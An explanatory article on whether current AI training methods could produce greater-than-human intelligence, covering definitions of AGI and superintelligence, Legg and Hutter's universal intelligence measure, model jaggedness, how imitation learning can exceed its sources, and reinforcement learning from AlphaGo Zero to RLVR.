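# Would current AI training lead to greater-than-human intelligence, and could that intelligence cure disease?

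## What greater-than-human intelligence means and how today's models are trained

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), one step below it, is a system about as able as a typical person at most of those tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. Many developers expect the systems that come after AGI to cure most diseases.

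That expectation combines three claims, some of which could be true while others are false: that current training methods can carry a model past human level, that intelligence is what medicine is short of, and that a model able to cure diseases would be disposed to do so. Genewein and colleagues, for instance, think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of systems count, but they decline to promise that a superintelligence could "cure" ageing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measuring what a system can do from measuring what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. Researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend.

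### AGI and superintelligence

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, to describe systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001. Later definitions differ on which person the machine has to match. Burnell and colleagues would test a system on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compare its scores with those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of those adults on each. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to match a well-educated adult, and adapts psychologists' test batteries into a score on which 100% means AGI.

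Some researchers think it is misguided to define general intelligence by comparison with humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it cannot make a machine general. It also rejects the popular definition in terms of "most economically valuable work", because paid work is only a subset of tasks. The paper's criticism is a strong objection to the word "general" but a weaker one to comparing machines with people, since one can still ask whether a machine does what people do without claiming that either is general.

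Definitions of superintelligence usually start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which reserves the word for an intellect that performs far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest". This doesn't specify which humans, or how many of them working together. Genewein and colleagues do, and set a much stricter bar. The system must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they suggest tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The superintelligence would have to beat them reliably, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because with unlimited technology they could build a superintelligence and have it do the task.

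The difference between these thresholds matters for medicine. A system that beat the best individual in every field would, on a natural reading, satisfy Bostrom's definition. But it could still achieve less than a whole research field does in a decade, and new treatments usually draw on the work of many people. Genewein and colleagues place a system with expert ability across a broad set of tasks between AGI and superintelligence.

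The definition of greater-than-human intelligence depends as much on breadth as on level of performance. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. The Levels of AGI scheme, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), grades performance and breadth separately, and it classes protein-structure prediction as a narrow ability however good the predictions are.

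### A formula for general intelligence

A human IQ score would be little help here. It locates a person relative to a population, and it has no natural meaning for machines that might differ from people, and from each other, by orders of magnitude. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute measure instead. They started from an informal idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

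$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment. It fixes what the agent observes and how much reward it receives after each action, so the goal is part of the environment. A game or a puzzle can be an environment.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
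- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the weighted total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their examples is a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom earns a small reward on every turn. Climbing earns nothing, but on the next turn the agent slides down and earns sixteen times what it would have earned by resting on that turn. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs. The agent that plans ahead therefore has a higher $V$ for this environment, even though the formula has no term for planning.

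The weighting makes the measure favour breadth. If there were only two environments, one of 10 bits and one of 20, a specialist that earned the full reward of 1 in the 20-bit environment and nothing in the other would score $2^{-20}$, about one millionth. A generalist that earned 0.3 in both would score roughly 300 times higher. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, has very low universal intelligence because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue earns little in the others.

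Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ for a real system because it depends on $K$, which can't be computed in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output would require running every shorter program, but some of those never stop, and no general procedure can tell which. The sum also runs over infinitely many environments, so any practical test can only use a sample. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

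A more basic dispute is over the preference for simplicity. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone predicts 10, although a certain fourth-degree polynomial fits those numbers equally well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights. A technical worry is that program length depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts $K$ by no more than a fixed amount, but Genewein and colleagues concede that this may matter in practice.

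The measure provides a continuous scale of intelligence, although Genewein and colleagues do not use it literally and it cannot be expected to yield a number. People have no special position on the scale, and Legg and Hutter admit that they do not know where a human would fall. Nothing in the formula sets a ceiling at human level, but the formula does not show whether any existing training method can move a system up the scale.

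### Why ability is uneven

Real AI systems perform unevenly across tasks, which researchers call jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring it by taking a model's score on each task, subtracting the human average and dividing by the human standard deviation. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 standard deviations above the human average on the mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, so its results were higher on both tasks and closer together. Two tasks are too few to establish a general pattern, and Morris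 and colleagues use them only to illustrate the method. The human comparison groups also differ, since people who enter a mathematics competition are far better at mathematics than most.

AI abilities look uneven partly because we compare them with human ones. People find seeing easy and algebra hard because of how human brains work, and the same tasks need not be easy or hard for a computer. By 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed that high-level reasoning takes relatively little computation and low-level perception takes a great deal. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth under Morris and colleagues' definition, even though people are good at some things and bad at others.

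Training also contributes to jaggedness. Models tend to do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, and Morris and colleagues suggest that some later stages of training may make models' strengths more pronounced by pushing them towards specific targets. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests a different cause, missing faculties, above all metacognition, the monitoring of one's own performance. Students use metacognition when they work harder after a bad mark. Without that kind of self-correction, a system can let a small mistake grow through a long task, even when it beats people at each step taken alone. These explanations lead to different forecasts. If jaggedness comes from what developers chose to train on, more training of the right sort should reduce the weaknesses, whereas a missing faculty might require a new method. The improvement from one Gemini model to the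 next is compatible with either explanation.

The weak spots of such a system are hard for users to see. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence next to areas of high error, where a small change in phrasing can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Good average performance is therefore poor evidence that the system will answer a particular question correctly.

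### What digital systems have that brains lack

Even a system with only human-level judgement would differ from a person in ways that affect how capable it could become. Genewein and colleagues list the differences that grow as computers improve. Language models already take in several books in seconds, and more hardware can shorten their internal processing or run many lines of reasoning at once. Current models have also memorised large parts of the internet, and their working memory can become far larger than a person's. Unlike a human mind, a program can also move to a better computer.

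Copying is probably the most consequential item on the list. An operator can duplicate an AI system exactly, including everything it has learned, and pause, restore or delete the copies. It takes years to train each human specialist, but once one AI specialist is trained, an operator can run as many copies as the available hardware allows. The copies can also pool what they learn by replaying one another's recorded experiences, and identical copies can merge the adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings. If enough copies could do AI research, they might set off the runaway improvement that the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

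Genewein and colleagues have some reservations. Adding copies does not make any single copy more intelligent, so the benefit depends on how well a large group can divide up a problem. A recording of someone else's actions is sometimes not enough to learn how to act. Brains may also have an advantage in energy use, because analogue computation could in principle be more efficient. And Neil Lawrence has argued that people form deep, compact ideas about the world because they can take in and give out so little information, so a machine without that limit might never need to form them. Models seem to pick up many of these ideas from human writing anyway, but it is unclear whether they pick up enough.

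### How developers train current models

Today's models are neural networks, layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training changes those strengths, called weights, to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a sequence of stages, though developers often overlap and repeat them.

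Pretraining comes first and gives the model most of its breadth. The developer collects a vast body of text, most of it written by people, and trains the network to predict the next piece of text from what precedes it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the correct continuation more probable. To predict well across science papers, novels and program code, the network has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how arguments work. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully.

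Fine-tuning makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of the outputs they want, such as good answers to questions or, for a medical application, a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they prefer. Developers can also use examples from a stronger model, a technique called distillation. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation makes capable models easier to build, but because it requires a stronger model, it cannot directly advance the frontier.

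Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with a program. The model attempts a problem, the program checks whether the proof is valid or the code passes its tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Because the checks are automatic, developers can repeat the cycle on a scale that human graders could not match, and the model does not need to have seen a person solve the problem. The method suits mathematics and programming, where right answers are easy to recognise. It is much harder to apply when no program can immediately determine the answer, such as whether a drug will help patients.

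Test-time compute is the computing power that a finished model spends on a particular problem. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, use the most of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle as an example: what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned? A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube" and explained away the clue about darkness. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. Developers can also use test-time compute by having a model make many attempts and then selecting one. Longer reasoning is sometimes repetitive or irrelevant, but the report attributes a growing share of recent progress to test-time compute and the later stages of training. Earlier gains came mostly from larger models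 and more pretraining.

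## How a model can outperform the people whose text it learned from

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people wrote, including their mistakes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argued that an imitator should generally be no better than whoever it imitates, and gave this as one reason to expect other training methods to beat imitation in the long run. The paper also pointed out that people's actions are a poor record of their thinking. Someone may solve a problem by noticing an analogy with a quite different one, and a model that sees only the solution has little from which to learn that insight. As an exception, the paper allowed that an imitator could outperform people by acting faster and by smoothing out inconsistencies in their behaviour. Later work has shown that this smoothing can improve performance a lot, and that models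 can also outperform people in other ways.

### What counts as outperforming

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for a model doing better than every one of the people or programs whose output it learned to imitate. Formally, a model transcends its sources when

$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\hat f) > \max_{i} R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i)$$

- $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the experts. Each takes an input, such as a question or a chess position, and gives a probability to every possible output. "Expert" means only a source of training data, however unskilled.
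- $\hat f$ is the model that best fits the experts' combined output.
- $p_{\text{test}}$ is the mix of inputs in the test.
- $R$ is the expected reward over that mix, for instance the share of questions answered correctly.

A model transcends the experts if it does better than the best single expert over the whole test. A model that knew law as well as a good lawyer and medicine as well as a good doctor would transcend both on a test of the two subjects, without surpassing either in their own field. That is a much lower bar than the one Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence.

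The definition also makes the old objection precise. Suppose that every expert contributes equally to the data on every input. A model that fits the data perfectly then reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. The objection is therefore correct for a model that gives each answer exactly as often as its sources did. A model can outperform the best expert only if it chooses its answers differently or the experts write about different things.

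### Averaging out errors

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the people whose text it learned from. The simplest is to average out their errors. Suppose each expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of 11 such experts is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. This happens because each expert is more likely to be right than wrong, and the more experts vote, the less likely it is that most of them are wrong by chance.

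This gain depends on the experts making their mistakes independently. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority answer of 101 experts is right 60% of the time, the same as one expert's. Partial overlap also reduces the gain. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that everybody believes the same falsehood on 30% of questions, and that on the rest each expert is independently right six times in seven. Each expert is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of any size can be right at most 70% of the time. Taking the majority answer would therefore not correct a medical myth that most doctors believed.

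A language model can take such a vote through its temperature, a setting that controls how it turns probabilities into an answer. If 60% of the sources answer yes to a question, a well-fitted model gives yes a probability of 0.6. At temperature 1 it answers yes 60% of the time, so it reproduces its sources' error rate. Lower temperatures widen the gap between likely and unlikely answers. The usual formula raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and then rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature of 0.1 turns 60% into about 98%. Near zero, the model almost always gives the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperature is necessary for transcendence when all the experts contribute equally to every input. They also proved that a low-temperature model trained on a single expert can outperform that expert, if the expert is basically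 right but makes random slips.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings give a fairly direct measure of skill. They started from about a billion games people played on the website Lichess in 2023, and trained small neural networks to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They did not give the models the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games between players rated up to 1300, and a third on games between players rated up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its levels.

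At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. For the model capped at 1000, that is about 450 to 500 points above the best player in its training data. The advantage appeared only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 did not outperform the players in its training data.

Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This is consistent with weak players usually making sensible moves but occasionally blundering. If they blunder in different positions, the most common move in a given position is rarely a blunder.

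Zhang and colleagues think the effect disappeared at 1500 because the data lacked variety. A player rated 1000 may play something like a 1500 player with noise added, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. In positions that came up often, they found that players' choices of move became less varied as the rating cap rose. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the check left out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. Whatever the reason, voting stopped helping at a level far below that of strong human players.

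Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, but that test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

Abreu and colleagues tried the same thing with facts. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, an open database, and replaced the names with invented ones so that no model could already have learned them. Each fact links two entities, as in "the capital of X is Y". They then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on paragraphs about the entities written by simulated experts, each with a mixture of true and false beliefs. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

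Experts who are right only 20% of the time can still be useful voters when a question has many possible wrong answers. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts choose the true answer and the other 80 split their votes among different names, so the true answer usually gets the most votes. On a yes-or-no question, those 80 would all choose the same wrong answer and outvote the 20. Real errors are less evenly spread than this, and Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions.

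### Choosing the right expert

Shared misconceptions do less damage if people write mostly about what they know. A lawyer writes more about law than a cryptographer does, so most of a model's training text on legal questions comes from people who understand them. A model that imitates this text is mostly imitating lawyers. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence by this route requires

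$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x) - g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is expert $a$'s expected reward on question $x$, and $g(a|x)$ is the probability that a piece of text about $x$ comes from $a$. In words, experts who are better on a question must also tend to write more about it.

Suppose the lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptographic ones, and the cryptographer the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 60%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that reproduces the mix of their answers scores 78%, even without low-temperature sampling. If both write equally about each subject, the model scores 60%, the same as either of them.

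In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided their invented facts into 5,000 fields and gave each expert a different pattern of knowledge. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, a model that learned from enough experts reached nearly perfect accuracy. The model was more accurate when the experts kept more closely to the fields they knew. But the researchers tested only experts who mostly did so. Even at the loosest setting, an expert was five times as likely to write down a fact from a field it knew fully as one from a field it knew nothing about. Plenty of online writing about medicine comes from people with no training in it, so real writers may stray from their fields more than these experts did.

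### Combining knowledge that no one expert holds

A model can also answer a question that no one whose text it learned from could answer. Suppose a biologist knows that a disease depends on a protein, and a chemist who has never heard of the disease knows a compound that blocks that protein. Neither can identify the compound as a possible treatment, but a model that learned from both their papers might.

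Abreu and colleagues tested two-step questions of this kind on a version of Meta's Llama with one billion parameters. The training data included 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert knew, to teach the model the format. The model learned nearly all of the individual facts, but on questions that joined two experts' knowledge it was right only 34% of the time, against 20% for a baseline that used statistical shortcuts. Rewording the training paragraphs in various ways raised accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised accuracy to over 60%.

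Writing out the name of the protein helps because it splits the question into two parts, each of which some expert whose writing is in the training data could answer. The model only has to choose the right expert for each part.

The 34% result is discouraging because the model had learned both facts and usually failed to combine them. Preliminary tests suggested that a larger model would do only slightly better. However, today's reasoning models routinely write out intermediate steps, so the 60% result is probably the better guide to their performance. Still, a small world of invented names and formulaic sentences is very different from biology.

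All of these gains come from recombining what people already know. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model could find solutions that human experts can't. Abreu and colleagues exclude "skill discovery" from their scheme. Recombination could still be very valuable, because no scientist reads more than a small fraction of the literature. A model that could reliably connect findings across the literature would find answers that nobody has, though it would find them using human concepts.

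### The abstraction barrier

The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that a model trained mainly on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner, whose argument comes from *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper about consciousness. Lerchner holds that the physical world is continuous, and that only an agent with experiences can divide it into symbols by deciding which physical states count as the same thing. On this view, a language model inherits concepts such as force and causality from people who extracted them from the world, but cannot extract new ones itself.

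Genewein and colleagues support the hypothesis with a thought experiment about a model that learns from as much text as today's models do, but text containing only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, how quickly models have caught up with people on tests is a poor guide to their future progress, because the tests cover only what humans have already worked out.

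But no person in 1600 could have derived general relativity either. The theory took centuries of work by many people, as well as many new observations, so failing to derive it would not be a weakness specific to the model. A fairer comparison would give the model the same instruments and time that people had.

Lerchner's premise is also open to dispute. Even if meaning requires an agent with experiences, useful prediction might not. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the internal states of their chess model, which was never shown a board, they found that positions grouped partly by which side was ahead. This falls far short of inventing a new concept, because people already had this one and the game records included the results. But it suggests that a model can recover an abstraction that nobody explained to it.

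Genewein and colleagues reply that large groups of copies might still exceed human level, but that would leave the barrier in place for any single system, and it is unclear why a group would escape it if all its members had the same concepts. Their more direct reply is that systems could learn from trial and error in the world instead of only from text, although the systems would then have to wait for physical experiments. They also note that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which combine language models with automated search, have found mathematical constructions beyond their training data. However, a new construction need not involve a new concept.

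Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Researchers can test this version of the question with models trained only on old text. One such model is Talkie, whose developers cite Hassabis's question in a report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie as one of the largest models of its kind, with 13 billion parameters and a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1930. Researchers have to train such models from scratch because telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably work. Modern AI text recognition can also introduce present-day facts when old books are scanned, so Talkie's developers used conventional software.

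So far the results are modest. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well models predict text from before and after their cut-off dates. By its error measure, Talkie's base model does about 41% worse on later text, a model with a 1913 cut-off about 30% worse, and a Llama model with a 2023 cut-off 42% worse. The models with earlier cut-offs are therefore not unusually bad at predicting later text. However, predicting later text is not the same as forming a new theory.

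GPT-1900 is closer to what Hassabis had in mind. Its developer trained it on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on physics texts, and then used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* gives a score of 0.58 on a physics evaluation and refers readers to a later version that does better. But the developer chose the observations knowing which ones had led to modern physics, and part of the difficulty in 1900 was telling which ones mattered.

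These models are also far smaller than today's leading systems and have far less text to learn from, so it would be weak evidence for the barrier if they failed to find relativity. If one did find it, that would be strong evidence against the barrier, provided no later physics had leaked into the training data.

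## How reinforcement learning and search go beyond human examples

A model that imitates human text can outperform the people who wrote it, but mostly by recombining what they already know. Reinforcement learning depends less on human examples because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. The clearest demonstration is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 to play the board game Go without showing it any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that they avoided relying on human knowledge because it is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems.

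### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the search looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far, but also tries some moves it has rarely explored. The search usually selects much stronger moves than the network would alone.

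Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how training uses this difference. The program plays against itself and searches before every move. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to bring its suggestions closer to what the search chose and its forecasts closer to the actual result. The better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from. Each adjustment reduces this quantity:

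$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

- $z$ is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $v$ is the network's forecast. The first term penalises wrong forecasts.
- $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the search's probabilities for the moves and $\mathbf{p}$ the network's. The second term is smallest when they match.
- $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The last term discourages very large weights, and $c$ sets how strongly.

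AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate strong human players. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played previously unknown variants more often. If the abstraction barrier exists, it therefore limits learning from human text and doesn't apply to every neural network.

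Search also made the trained network much stronger, an early example of how much test-time compute can add. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, it was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games. The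 method was general, but each program was narrow because the researchers trained a separate copy for each game.

Go suited this method unusually well. AlphaGo Zero knew the rules perfectly, so it could simulate the consequences of any move without error. Every game ended within 722 moves with a winner that a program could compute, so every game gave the network something to learn from, and the computer could play millions of them. Self-play also supplied an opponent of the right strength at every stage. Medicine offers far fewer of these advantages, since nobody knows all the rules by which the body works.

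### One training step on a language model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, often shortened to RLVR, applies trial and error to language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version that starts from a base model and uses no human examples of reasoning. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem. A program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, which in the simplest case is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

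$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $A_i$ is the "advantage" of answer $i$, which measures how much higher its reward is than the group's average. The denominator is the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose, for example, that the model makes eight attempts and one is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. Training then makes the text of the correct attempt more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers, with a limit on how far one training step can change the model. All the text in an attempt shares the same advantage, so training also reinforces any useless or mistaken steps in the correct attempt. If seven of the eight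 attempts had been correct, each would have had an advantage of only about +0.38, so a correct attempt has more effect when correct attempts are rare.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system that discards such groups and draws more problems until it has enough with both successes and failures. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this favours problems of medium difficulty and may limit progress on the hardest. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no success. *Reinforce-Ada* varies the number of attempts from problem to problem, while *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantages of the rare correct answers. Neither method helps with a problem that the model never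 solves. AlphaGo Zero avoided this difficulty because one side won each game, however badly both played.

During reinforcement learning, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had not shown it how. However, the base model had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning and may have learned these habits from it.

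### New abilities or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A model that scores low when given a single attempt may therefore still be able to solve the problem when given many.

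*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds. On one benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Tests on programming and visual problems showed the same pattern.

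For example, a test might have two problems. The base model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, so average accuracy on one attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, though, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

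Lucky guesses probably don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two competition problems. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's reasoning, beat its own base model at every number of attempts.

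Two papers from 2026 support this view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* finds that training changes a model's final outputs without changing how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* studies problems that a base model solves only occasionally. Ordinary training can make the model lose the ability to solve them, and the paper proposes a method to preserve that ability. But the paper tested only one family of models on two mathematics benchmarks, and its method doesn't add new abilities.

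Other researchers have found gains beyond the base model. *ProRL* (2025), by a team at the chip company Nvidia, trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider variety of tasks. It reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model never solved, no matter how many attempts it made. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving others, and those losses increasingly offset the gains. A fall in the total number of problems solved can therefore hide new abilities. When the researchers used only updates from problems with no successes in eight attempts, the model solved a larger share of difficult benchmark problems within 256 attempts than the base model did.

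Failing 256 times does not prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256. So the model may already have had some of the "new" abilities but succeeded with them very rarely.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that makes the disagreement less important. A long solution is correct only if every step is correct, so the chance of success falls exponentially with length. If a problem takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 38,000 attempts and will almost certainly fail if given only 256. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will solve the problem 37% of the time. Yue and colleagues' measure would count this as a new ability, even though the model could already do each step most of the time.

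The evidence suggests that short training of small models mostly improves reliability, and that longer training or training aimed at hard problems can improve more than that. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would let a model surpass its base. Their experiments are a limited guide to the leading systems because, as Genewein and colleagues note, the later stages of training have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit they found is the base model's best result over many attempts, which need not be near human level.

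Greater reliability can also be valuable by itself. If 1% of a model's proposed experiments work, a laboratory has to run about 100 to find one that does. If half work, it has to run about two.

### Searching over programs

A system can also find new solutions without changing the language model. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, a person supplies a starting program and another that scores it. Language models propose changes to the code, the scorer runs each new version, and the system keeps promising versions to build on in the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method in use since 1969. Genewein and colleagues also credit AlphaEvolve with improving the circuits of production chips.

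This kind of search is far more efficient than making many separate attempts, because it saves partial progress. Suppose a solution needs three improvements, and each proposal has a 1% chance of containing any particular one. The chance of getting all three in a single proposal is one in a million. If the system can keep each improvement it finds, in any order, it will need about 180 proposals on average. This only works if each improvement raises the score by itself, so the search can easily miss an idea that scores worse until all its parts are in place.

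### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue for using these methods much more broadly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think that human data is running out as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics and science, and that it cannot contain discoveries people have not yet made. They expect future systems to learn mostly from long periods of interaction with the world. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

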